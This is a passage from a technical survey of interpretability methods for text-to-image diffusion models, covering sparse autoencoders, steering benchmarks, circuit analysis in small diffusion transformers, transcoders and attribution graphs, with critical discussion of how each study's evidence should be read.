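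An edit can also work well at a place that nobody found by localisation. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replaced the narrow layer that carries text information from the encoder into the denoiser with a network whose features they could switch off separately. On FLUX.1, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the methods they compared it with. The methods differ in more than their location, so the result does not show that this layer is the best site. But it is a sensible place to block a concept, wherever the model stores it, because all the text information must pass through it.

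The place to edit also depends on which output has to change. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) studied models that produce both text and pictures, and found that a successful edit to their written answers only weakly predicted a change in their pictures. A small change inside the language model can alter the next word, but it alters the picture only if it is still present in the vectors that reach the image generator.

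### Software for running interventions

Comparing many sites fairly requires using the same prompts, seeds and measures for each. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source toolkit for this. In a settings file, the user specifies the model, prompts, layers and denoising steps, and whether to scale, zero or corrupt the activations. The software runs the experiments, records the seeds and model version, and ranks the sites by their effect. It also supports steering, sparse autoencoders and transferring activations between models.

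In one demonstration, the best place to intervene depended on the prompt. The researchers trained small interventions to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL. For Simba, the cartoon lion, the intervention worked in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the grid. For the film character Jack Sparrow, it worked best in the half that enlarges the grid, but there it also made the picture match the prompt less well, and the CLIPScore for "A photo of Jack Sparrow" fell from 0.32 to 0.25.

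The toolkit is designed to work with different architectures, but the published demonstrations use only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, both of which have U-Net denoisers. Support for transformer models like FLUX is still planned, so comparing the two kinds of denoiser requires other software for the transformer.

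## Breaking activations into separate visual features

A layer that controls one concept can also affect others. When Jiang and colleagues gave neutral text to the positions that mattered most for nudity, ordinary pictures got worse too. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the concepts within a layer. They rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one visual concept. Unlike linear probes, they need no labels for training.

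### Why single neurons mix concepts

A neuron here is one of the numbers in an activation. If a network gave every concept its own neuron, it could represent only as many concepts as it has neurons. The middle layers of Stable Diffusion XL have 1,280 numbers per image patch, far fewer than the number of things people want pictures of. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular combination of all the numbers. Researchers call this superposition.

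Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, and that the layer has to represent three textures:

| Texture | Direction |
|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) |
| Metal | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sand | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Metal with a strength of 2 gives the activation (−1.2, 1.6), and sand with a strength of 2 gives (−1.2, −1.6). The first neuron has the same value in both cases, so its value alone does not distinguish metal from sand, but the two neurons' values together do.

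Activations with more dimensions can hold many more directions. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a mathematical result that at least $e^{d\epsilon^2/8}$ directions of length 1 fit into $d$ dimensions if the overlap (dot product) between any two may be as high as $\epsilon$. For 1,280 dimensions and an overlap of up to 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions. But overlapping directions interfere with each other, so representing concepts this way works well only if few of them are present in a patch at once.

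### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder and loss

The autoencoder that turns pictures into latents compresses its input. A sparse autoencoder does the reverse, turning 1,280 numbers into perhaps 5,120 coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its encoder computes the coefficients $s$ from an activation $h$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}})\big),\qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b_{\text{pre}}$$

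TopK is the sparsity rule. It keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The matrices and the constants $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{act}}$ are learned. Training minimises

$$L=\lVert h-h'\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h-h'_{\text{aux}}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, which has a small weight ($\alpha=1/32$ in Surkov and colleagues' work), is the error when the activation is rebuilt using only "dead" features, which have stayed at zero for a long stretch of training. Including this term gives dead features a chance to become useful.

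TopK has two common alternatives. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the coefficients to the loss, which discourages large coefficients. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets coefficients below it to zero.

In the example with three textures, suppose the encoder uses the three directions as its weights and adds no constants. For the metal activation (−1.2, 1.6), the dot products with fur, metal and sand are −1.2, 2 and −0.56. With $k=1$, the encoder keeps only metal, with a coefficient of 2, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

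Adding fur with a strength of 1 changes the activation to (−0.2, 1.6). The dot products are now −0.2, 1.4 and −1.16. Even with two features allowed, the encoder gives metal 1.4 instead of 2 and misses the fur, leaving a squared error of 0.64. The directions of fur and metal overlap strongly, so each feature lowers the other's dot product. Training can adjust the encoder to reduce such errors, and in 1,280 dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller.

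### From raw activations to a tested feature

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a site. Surkov and colleagues removed each of the 11 blocks with cross-attention in turn and kept the four with the greatest effect on the picture.
2. Generate pictures from many prompts and save the activation of every patch.
3. Train the autoencoder, then check its reconstruction error and how many features it uses.
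4. Label the features. For each one, find the patches that activate it most strongly and have a person or a vision-language model describe what they share.
5. Steer. Add a multiple of the feature's direction to chosen patches, and generate again with the same prompt and seed.
6. Measure side effects, for example with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look.

In step 5, researchers usually add the direction to the original activation instead of replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction. Surkov and colleagues' dictionaries with ten active features explained only 59 to 74 per cent of the variance in the activations, so replacing the activations would have altered the picture even without steering.

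### Composition, detail and style in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, which can make a picture in one step. They ran 1.5 million prompts and recorded what each of the four blocks added to each of 256 patches, which gave 384 million vectors per block. They trained dictionaries of 5,120 features for each block on these vectors.

The researchers called one block "composition" because removing it changed the sizes, positions and framing of objects. A "detail" block added local features such as buttons and collars, and a "style" block added most colours and textures. The bottleneck had no clear role. Users of the model already knew the composition and style blocks by these names.

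The table shows three measurements for each block. The first is the average CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activate the same feature, with the figure for neurons in brackets. The average similarity was 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt. The second is how much the colours vary within the area where a feature is active. The third is how much the pixels changed inside and outside that area when the researchers strongly suppressed the feature. Colour differences could range from 0 to 765.

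| Block | Similarity, features (neurons) | Colour variation | Change inside / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 0.76 (0.65) | 86 | 148 / 116 |
| Bottleneck | 0.70 (0.67) | 85 | 69 / 32 |
| Detail | 0.74 (0.67) | 86 | 105 / 38 |
| Style | 0.73 (0.66) | 74 | 125 / 27 |

The measurements fit the block names. Features in the composition block changed the picture almost as much outside their active area as inside it, while those in the style block acted locally and responded to more uniform colours. The paper's caption reverses "inside" and "outside", but its text makes the order clear.

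To label the composition block's features, the researchers gave GPT-4o pictures with increasing levels of activation, alongside copies that hid the inactive areas. Some labels were specific, such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles", and others were vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The researchers considered the labels for the other blocks too poor to use.

To test the labels, the researchers found the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each one. The labelled feature was active somewhere in 60 per cent of the pictures generated from these prompts, compared with 6 per cent for random prompts. It could have been inactive in the other 40 per cent because the label was poor, the feature responded to only part of a concept, or the picture did not follow the prompt.

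### The RIEBench transfer test

To compare features with other ways of editing activations, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. Each case has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. The model draws both from the same noise, and a segmentation program marks the pig and the bunny. The researchers then rank the features by

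$$\gamma_i=\frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}}-\frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}}$$

where $s_i$ is the average coefficient of feature $i$ over the marked area. They generate the bunny again while adding the highest-ranked features and subtracting the lowest-ranked. A good method makes the picture fit the pig prompt better, as measured by CLIP, while changing it as little as possible, as measured by LPIPS.

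The benchmark has 296 cases in nine categories. In eight of them, features gave a better trade-off than either neurons or activation steering, which transfers the block's whole output for the marked area. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

Activation steering was still highly effective. As the researchers transferred more features, the result approached that of steering, apart from the reconstruction error. The main advantage of a dictionary here is that it can transfer part of the difference between two pictures. The researchers kept only cases where both pictures matched their prompts and the segmentation was correct, so the results may be worse on messier examples.

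The RIEBench results only partly support the division into blocks. Most of the selected features came from the style block for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from the detail block for the other categories. Few came from the composition block, although its features had strong effects when the researchers added them by hand. The paired pictures start from the same noise, so their compositions may differ little.

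### From one step to many

Without further training, the dictionaries also worked on SDXL Turbo's four-step process and on ordinary Stable Diffusion XL with 20 or more steps. Explained variance stayed high throughout, and the set of active features changed little after the early steps.

Classifier-free guidance required a change in the steering method. Suppose that adding a feature shifts the noise prediction by $\delta$. If the researcher adds the feature to the runs with and without the prompt, the guided prediction changes by

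$$(1+w)\,\delta-w\,\delta=\delta$$

Adding the feature only to the run with the prompt changes the prediction by $(1+w)\,\delta$. Adding it there and subtracting it from the other run changes the prediction by $(1+2w)\,\delta$. With $w=4$, these changes are $5\delta$ and $9\delta$, compared with $\delta$ when the feature is added to both runs. The real network isn't this linear, but Surkov and colleagues saw the same pattern. A tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when they added it to both runs, even at double strength, and worked best when they added it to one run and subtracted it from the other.

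### Dead features and automatic labels in FLUX

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX with 12 billion weights. Their first dictionaries explained more than 60 per cent of the variance, but over 99 per cent of the features were dead. Most of the variance in FLUX's activations lies in a few dozen directions, and the remaining features all described those directions.

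The auxiliary loss for dead features was not enough on its own. Rescaling the activations before training so that all directions had equal variance reduced the share of dead features to under 30 per cent.

To label the features, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash pictures with the active areas painted blue and had it describe the common pattern. The same model then judged, one picture at a time, whether the description fitted the blue area. Features generally scored higher than neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. The paper shows the scores only as a histogram, without averages. The test used pictures that strongly activate each feature, so it does not show whether the description also fits many pictures that leave the feature inactive.

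Dictionaries with similar scores can also capture different kinds of features. A second type of dictionary, built from selected activations instead of learned directions, scored about as well as the autoencoders. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found that it mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoders captured more objects, such as hats and faces.

Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. An anime feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect if it does not fit the image that earlier layers have started. The strength of the intervention may matter too. Surkov and colleagues added FLUX features to the output of layer 18 and every later layer, and showed examples where this worked well.

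### When composition and style become fixed

A one-step model cannot show when a concept appears during generation. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) therefore studies Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps, using separate dictionaries for the beginning, middle and end.

To label features without a language model, the researchers used other networks to name and outline the objects in pictures from 40,000 prompts. A feature received an object's name if its active area matched the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. This method takes little enough computation to use on large numbers of pictures, but it can label only things that have outlines. For style features, the researchers also had to look at the pictures.

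Using these labels, they predicted where each noun in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the finished picture. At the first step, when the denoiser's estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable, the predictions from the bottleneck had a mean IoU of about 0.26. This is a rough guess at the layout, since marking the whole picture scored about 0.2 in Tang and colleagues' test on other pictures. The predictions improved greatly by the middle of generation and little after that.

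Interventions gave causal evidence for the same order. The researchers tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. This worked in the early steps, but by the middle steps the objects no longer moved. In one picture, adding the book features in the middle steps turned a teacup into a second book and left the original book in place.

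To change the style, the researchers added features for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes to the whole picture. In the early steps, the features rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. In the middle steps, they changed the style and kept the layout. In the last steps, they changed only small details of texture.

The early result is harder to interpret than the others. Tinaz and colleagues chose style features from the middle dictionary, then looked in the early dictionary for the features with the most similar labels. The early steps may have no style features, or the matched features may have been the wrong ones. Moving objects in the early steps also required strong interventions, probably because skip connections and the guidance run without a prompt let information bypass the edited layer.

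### Following one feature across steps

If each step has its own dictionary, feature 1,722 at step 10 is unrelated to feature 1,722 at step 40. A shared dictionary keeps the numbering consistent across steps, but it fixes each feature's direction, even though the activations change as the noise disappears.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained a single autoencoder on whole sequences of activations. They took the activations of each patch in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six moments, so that a feature becomes a series of six directions. The difficulty is that most of an activation carries over from the previous moment. A linear prediction from one moment to the next explained 67 per cent of the variance, and an autoencoder trained on the raw sequence would spend many of its features on this repetition. They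 therefore kept the first activation and replaced each later one with the part that the prediction missed:

$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

The autoencoder receives the difference between a number's actual value and its predicted value. If the prediction is 1.8 and the actual value is 2.5, it receives 0.7. Something that appears at the third moment and then stays will therefore show up in these differences mostly at that moment.

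To test whether the features recorded when a change happened, the researchers switched the prompt at one of four known steps during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They then used a simple classifier to identify the step from the change in the coefficients. It was right 45 per cent of the time with the new method and 31 per cent with an autoencoder trained on the raw sequences, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Earlier switches change the picture more, so the size of the change makes the step easier to identify. When the researchers removed the size of the change, accuracy rose to 54 per cent for the new method and fell to 27 per cent for the autoencoder.

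Separate dictionaries for each step did even better, at 63 per cent, because the active features directly reveal the step, but they cannot be used to follow a feature through time. The new method also explained less of the variance in the raw activations, 47 per cent compared with 58. Yeung and colleagues say their analysis shows when and where a feature changes, but does not establish its meaning or causal role.

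### Testing 150 dictionaries

The studies so far each trained a few dictionaries and mostly illustrated steering with selected pictures. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, with 150 autoencoders trained on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The autoencoders covered five layers, three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the input, and each had a dictionary of 18,432 features.

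Good reconstruction was a poor guide to the quality of a dictionary. In an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt, one autoencoder explained 99.97 per cent of the variance but used only 1.5 per cent of its features. The researchers sampled 184 features from it, and only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures. In a late layer of the same model, another autoencoder explained less of the variance, 94.5 per cent, but used all its features.

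In FLUX, Shabalin and colleagues found that a few directions in the activations vary far more than the rest. If one direction has a variance of 10,000 and three others have a variance of 1 each, an autoencoder that reconstructs only the first explains 99.97 per cent of the variance. It misses the other three, although they may matter just as much for the picture. Setting the autoencoder's starting constant to the average activation increased the number of features in use in every comparison.

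To find a feature for a particular edit, Xu and colleagues cut out the 64 patches that activated each feature most strongly, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a model that gives matching pictures and texts similar vectors, turned the patches into vectors, and their weighted average $v_i$ represented the feature. A search for "red dress" may then return a feature for dresses of any colour. The researchers therefore also searched with the difference between two texts:

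$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;\big(t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})\big)^{\top}v_i$$

Here $t$ is SigLIP 2's vector for a text. They steered with the selected feature's direction, applying it only to patches inside the dress.

The benchmark tests 100 target properties, such as a striped shirt or an open umbrella, in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases. In half of the contexts, the prompt does not mention the property, and in the other half it specifies a conflicting one. The gain is the increase in similarity between the edited region and the target text, as measured by SigLIP 2.

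The reference method, Oracle Dense, also generates a picture from a prompt that includes the target property, then steers with the average difference between the two pictures' activations. Unlike a feature search, it therefore has access to the activations that the edit should produce. The table compares it with the best dictionary for each model, with all scores multiplied by 1,000. SANA is the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives, and the researchers steered it with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

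| Model | Gain, one feature | Gain, reference | Share of reference gain | Change outside region, feature / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 33.4 | 38.8 | 86% | 166 / 147 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 22.6 | 29.0 | 78% | 54 to 55 / 60 |
| SANA | 30.0 | 34.8 | 86% | 242 / 219 |

The shares averaged 79, 69 and 82 per cent over all 15 dictionaries for each model. On both SANA models, the best single feature achieved less than the reference and disturbed the rest of the picture more. Colours and patterns were easier to change than shapes and states, such as whether an umbrella was open.

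### How choosing the best strength flatters the results

Xu and colleagues tried ten steering strengths for every case and seed and reported only the highest gain, which inflates the result. If a feature had no real effect and its ten scores varied independently around zero, the highest would still average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The real scores come from the same seed at neighbouring strengths, so they are not independent, and the inflation is smaller but still positive.

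The reference method also had ten tries, so the comparison is fairer, but the problem remains. If the true gains were 20 for the feature and 30 for the reference method, the feature would achieve 67 per cent of the reference gain. If choosing the best strength adds 8 to both, the gains become 28 and 38, and the share rises to 74 per cent. Reporting the best of 15 dictionaries adds another selection step.

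SigLIP 2 also selected the feature, chose the strength and judged the result. A feature whose patches score highly for "wooden" under SigLIP 2 may therefore raise that score more than it makes the image look wooden to a person. A stricter test would set one strength for each feature using some cases, then measure the effect on other cases with a different judge. Giving a random feature the same ten tries would show how much gain selection alone produces.

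The comparison between the two kinds of search is more convincing because both had the same tries and judge. Searching with the difference between texts gave a higher average gain for all 15 dictionaries in all three models. On SANA-Sprint, the average gain rose from 21.8 to 30.6. The choice of feature therefore matters, even if the gains are too high.

### Features that respond to a concept without producing it

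A feature's label describes the patches that activate it, which the encoder determines. The effect of steering with the feature depends on what its decoder direction does in later layers. Training only requires the encoder and decoder to rebuild the activation together, so the loss doesn't reward a feature for changing the picture in a way that matches its label.

Many features in the composition block of SDXL Turbo appear to produce the same visual content they respond to. Surkov and colleagues activated each feature by itself with an empty prompt and compared the steered picture with the feature's label. The CLIP similarity was 0.19, almost as high as for pictures that naturally activated the feature (0.21) and well above that for random pictures (0.12). GPT-4o had not seen the steered pictures when it wrote the labels, so the similarity is good evidence of this effect.

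Features in the detail block behaved less consistently. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the nine most active features for one prompt, six had the expected effect and three, including one that responded to pavilions, did not. Most features in the bottleneck responded to recognisable things, such as necks or people in the background, but changing these features had only subtle effects.

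There are several possible reasons why a feature can respond to pavilions without producing them. It may record something that other features have already produced. Its direction may overlap with those of other concepts, so that adding it changes several things at once. Later layers may also use it only in combination with other features. Transcoders and attribution graphs are attempts to trace such combinations.

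Two further experiments by Xu and colleagues show how much a feature's ability to detect a concept can differ from its ability to remove it. A single SANA-Sprint feature distinguished pictures with nudity from those without, scoring 0.98 on 118 new pictures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried to remove ten artistic styles by reversing the feature most specific to each. In the best configurations, the style disappeared from 54 per cent of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44 per cent of Nitro's. Reversing a different style's feature removed the style from only 4 and 1 per cent, so the effect was specific. But the effect varied widely between styles, although the researchers chose every feature by the same activation rule. The method strongly suppressed "Mosaic" and barely affected "Neon Lines" on SANA-Sprint, and did the opposite on Nitro.

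With the average activation as the starting constant, TopK gave the most features with enough example patches to inspect, but the L1 penalty usually gave the largest steering gains.

A 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which Xu and colleagues cite, found that steering language models works better when researchers select features by their effect on the output instead of by what activates them. Testing all 18,432 features of an image model this way, at ten strengths each, would take 184,320 images for a single prompt and seed. Using the patches to shortlist 20 features would reduce this to 200 images, but it would miss any feature that produces the concept without responding to it.

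## Tracing how components and features combine

A feature that responds to pavilions but doesn't produce them on its own may still help produce them in combination with other features. A circuit is a set of components or features that together produce a behaviour. To establish one, researchers need to show what each part passes to the next, and that changing a part changes the picture in the way they would expect from the circuit. The clearest example comes from small models trained for the purpose.

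### Two attention heads that place a shape

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two shapes, one red and one blue, from captions such as "red square is above blue circle". The captions used three shapes and eight relations (left, right, above, below and the four diagonals), and simple image-processing code could check the results. The text entered through cross-attention, so all information about the prompt reached the denoiser through known layers.

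In one version, the text encoder gave each word a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence. The vector for "square" contained no information about the other words, so the denoiser had to combine the words itself. Its relation accuracy was 84 per cent. Without the position codes, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" have the same set of vectors, and accuracy was 21 per cent.

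The researchers averaged millions of attention maps by type of word and type of image patch, and found two heads that are mainly responsible for placing the shapes. Head 8 in layer 2 compares each patch's position with the relation word. For "above", its attention is strongest at the top of the grid and fades towards the bottom. This pattern is present from the first denoising step, when the latent is still noise. The head then adds a tag to the patches where the first shape should go. Head 3 in layer 4 becomes active a few steps later. It makes the tagged patches attend to the first shape's name and passes them information about that shape.

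When the researchers blocked the first head's attention to relation words, relation accuracy fell from 67 to 33 per cent. Two correct shapes placed at random would pass roughly 30 per cent of the time, because an upper-left position counted as "above". Blocking this one head therefore removed nearly all control over the relation. Blocking the other head's attention to shape words lowered shape accuracy only from 90 to 76 per cent, so other parts of the network must also supply shapes. Blocking other heads in the same way had little effect.

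These ablations show that both heads matter, but not that the shape head uses the relation head's output. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the shape head artificial patches made only of position codes and that output. The patches attended to "square", but without the relation head's output they showed no clear attention pattern.

### The same task with a T5 encoder

A model with the T5 text encoder learned the task about equally well but used a different circuit. T5 mixes information across the sentence before the denoiser receives it. Blocking attention to the relation word had little effect, while blocking attention to the second shape word cut accuracy by about half for shapes, for relations and for giving each shape its own colour. The researchers approximated the vector of that word as a sum:

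$$v \approx v_{\text{shape 2}}+v_{\text{colour 2}}+v_{\text{shape 1}}+v_{\text{relation}}$$

In the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they then subtracted the "lower left" vector from the vector for "square" and added three times the "lower right" vector. The circle moved to the lower right, and the shapes and colours stayed the same. This is causal evidence that a single token carries both the second object and the relation.

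This circuit failed when the researchers added one harmless word. The table gives relation accuracy in per cent and includes a third model with a CLIP encoder.

| Text encoder | "… is above blue circle" | "… is above the blue circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 84 | 86 |
| T5 | 81 | 50 |
| CLIP | 76 | 78 |

With "the" added to the prompt, the T5 model still drew the right shapes in the right colours. But averaged over all eight relations, the first shape was 34 pixels to the left of the second in pictures 128 pixels wide, when the average should be about zero. Adding "the" shifted the vector of the second shape word in a direction that the denoiser processed as a relation.

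Wang and colleagues attribute this fragility to reading everything from one token. But the CLIP model also relied mainly on the second shape word, and "the" did not harm it. A circuit of this type can evidently be robust, so the fragility must also depend on how each encoder changes a word's vector when the neighbouring words change.

### From coloured shapes to web-scale models

The small models show that a diffusion transformer can learn such circuits, and that the text encoder affects which one it learns. They are poor evidence for how a commercial model would fail, because their training captions never put "the" before a shape, while web captions use "the" in many positions. A model trained on web captions also has to place thousands of kinds of objects, many of which usually appear in particular parts of a picture.

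In a test on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model that also uses T5, only eight of 30 object pairs gave usable accuracy, consistent with the weak relation scores of many deployed models. For "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation word carried most of the spatial information and the nouns carried some, whereas the relation word had hardly mattered in the small T5 model. This analysis covers only one prompt, but it suggests that the small model was not a reliable guide even to a related large one. The researchers also identified three candidate heads in PixArt-Sigma from the heads' weights.

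Attention heads may be less clearly specialised in newer models. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) compared attention heads in FLUX.2-dev when the model produced correct and incorrect pictures, using 64 pictures for each of ten difficult prompts. The heads most sensitive to counts, attributes and spatial relations overlapped substantially. These three properties differed more in timing, with relations most visible at the earliest step tested. Yu and Lu did not change the heads, so these results are correlations.

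### Transcoders

If one head has many functions, features may be better units for a circuit than heads. But features from sparse autoencoders are hard to link into circuits. Each transformer block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token separately after the attention operation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an autoencoder's feature usually combines many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly. The effect of one feature on a later one therefore depends on what else is active in the MLPs between them.

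Their solution was the transcoder, a wide, sparse network that imitates an MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features therefore describe what the MLP does to its input.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, brought transcoders to text-to-image models, mainly FLUX.1 Schnell, which makes a picture in four steps. They trained one for the image tokens and one for the text tokens in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks, 32 in all, with 49,152 features each. A transcoder computes

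$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_t+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x_t$ is the MLP's input after a learned adjustment for the denoising step, $z$ holds the features' activations and $\hat y$ is the predicted output. Training minimises the prediction error, divided by the variance of the true output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. Without the adjustment for the step, text transcoders had about twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

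At equal sparsity, the transcoders predicted the MLP outputs about as well as comparable autoencoders reconstructed them, or slightly better. Replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once preserved the pictures' composition and style but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which earlier features raised or lowered a chosen feature, which features affected those, and so on back to the prompt and the noisy latent. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current form of the method for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Mazur and colleagues adapted it to also follow influences between text and image tokens.

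The graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step. For that case, the researchers build a simplified copy of the network with three changes. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back the error that the transcoder made on this input. They fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original run, and do the same for the scaling factors that keep activations in a moderate range. On this input, the copy gives the same output as the original apart from rounding, but the target feature's input $h$ is now a plain sum:

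$$h-b=\sum_s A_s,\qquad A_s=z_s\,(g_s\odot m_s)^{\top}d_s$$

The term $b$ collects the constants. An earlier feature $s$ has activation $z_s$ and direction $d_s$, and its block scales the MLP's output by fixed factors $m_s$ ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). The gradient $g_s$ measures how strongly $h$ responds to a change in the activations after that block. Error terms and the original inputs have similar formulas. One backward pass gives every contribution to one target.

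Tracing every contributing feature in this way would take far too many passes, so the procedure has a budget:

1. Compute all contributions to the target and drop those smaller than 0.001.
2. Rank the remaining features by their estimated influence on the target, and trace the top 50 in the same way.
3. Repeat until the budget of 1,000 backward passes is used up, which takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Count the contributions of features left untraced as error.
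4. Merge copies of the same feature at different positions.
5. Keep the features that account for 80 per cent of the influence among text tokens, and likewise among image tokens. Then remove the weakest connections.

For image features, a typical graph had about 10,400 nodes before merging, 900 after it and 310 after pruning. The pruned graph still had about 16,000 connections, so researchers interpreted only part of it, usually 50 to 100 nodes. Merging can also hide a feature that raises the target in one part of the picture and lowers it in another.

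The sum is exact only for the simplified copy, before any pruning. Changing a feature in the real model also changes the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an analysis with fixed attention weights can show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. They also warn that the copy may reach the same output by a different mechanism, so researchers have to test each proposed circuit in the original model.

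### The prompt's declining share

To see how the graphs change during generation, Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of four steps. They repeated this at steps with matching noise levels on FLUX.1-dev, which takes 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40. The table shows the average percentage of a graph's contributions that came from text tokens.

| Share of noise left | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
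|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.5 |
| about 75% | 28.6 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| about 50% | 11.1 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| about 25% | 5.4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |

By the last step, the image tokens already contain what the text contributed earlier, so a text share of 5.4 per cent at that step does not mean that the prompt determined only 5.4 per cent of the picture. The high text share at the start is unsurprising, because the image tokens then hold only noise.

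An intervention gave causal evidence that text influences the picture early in generation. The researchers changed the text features for "cat" in 12 prompts, with three seeds each. Changing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of the pictures, while changing them in the last two steps removed it from none. This agrees with evidence from probes and autoencoders that a picture's layout forms early.

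The researchers "suppressed" a feature by multiplying its activation by −30, or by −80 in the colour experiments, whereas multiplying by 0 would have simply removed it. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so this pushes the network hard in the opposite direction and far outside its usual range. Suppressing some control features in a similar way left the picture unchanged, so the strength of the intervention alone does not explain the effects. But that strength makes damage to the picture more likely, and a successful result does not show that the feature's normal activity was necessary.

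### Why a white stop sign comes out red

FLUX.1 Schnell usually draws a red sign for the prompt "a white stop sign on the road". The model may fail to encode "white", or it may encode the word and still draw the sign red.

Mazur and colleagues started from an image feature in layer 10 that is active on red areas of any object. In its graph, text features on the words "stop sign", associated with typically red things, raised the red feature. Features for "white" lowered it, so the model had represented that word, but their effect was weaker. With invented numbers, if "stop sign" contributes +6, "white" −2.5 and everything else +1.5, the total is +5 and the red feature stays active.

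If this explanation is right, weakening the red feature alone should often fail, because the associations remain and can act through other routes. Weakening the associated text features as well should work better. The researchers tested this on the stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. Without intervention, 16.7 per cent of the pictures had the requested colour. Suppressing the red feature corrected the colour for a minority of the seeds. Suppressing it together with three text features from its graph gave the requested colour for at least 26 of the 30 seeds on every prompt.

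### Choosing features with and without the graph

Changing four features might work better than changing one, regardless of how the four are chosen. The researchers therefore compared sets that each contained the red feature and three others, using eight prompts, including the original three, with 30 seeds each. Under one rule, they chose the text features most active on the prompt. Under another, they chose those whose activity differed most between the prompt and a neutral one, and under a third, those most often active along with the red feature over 48 prompts (co-activation). The figures are percentages of pictures.

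| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| With three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| With three chosen by contrast | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| With three chosen by co-activation | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| With three chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The 5.4-point difference in colour between the graph and co-activation is not statistically significant. The graph's clearer advantage is that it destroyed the object in fewer pictures, 33 of 240 (13.8 per cent) compared with 21.7 per cent for co-activation. But 30 of those 33 failures were for "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where the object was destroyed in every picture, and only three came from the other seven prompts. The method may be very safe for most objects and useless for those that people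 recognise by their colour, but eight prompts are too few to establish this.

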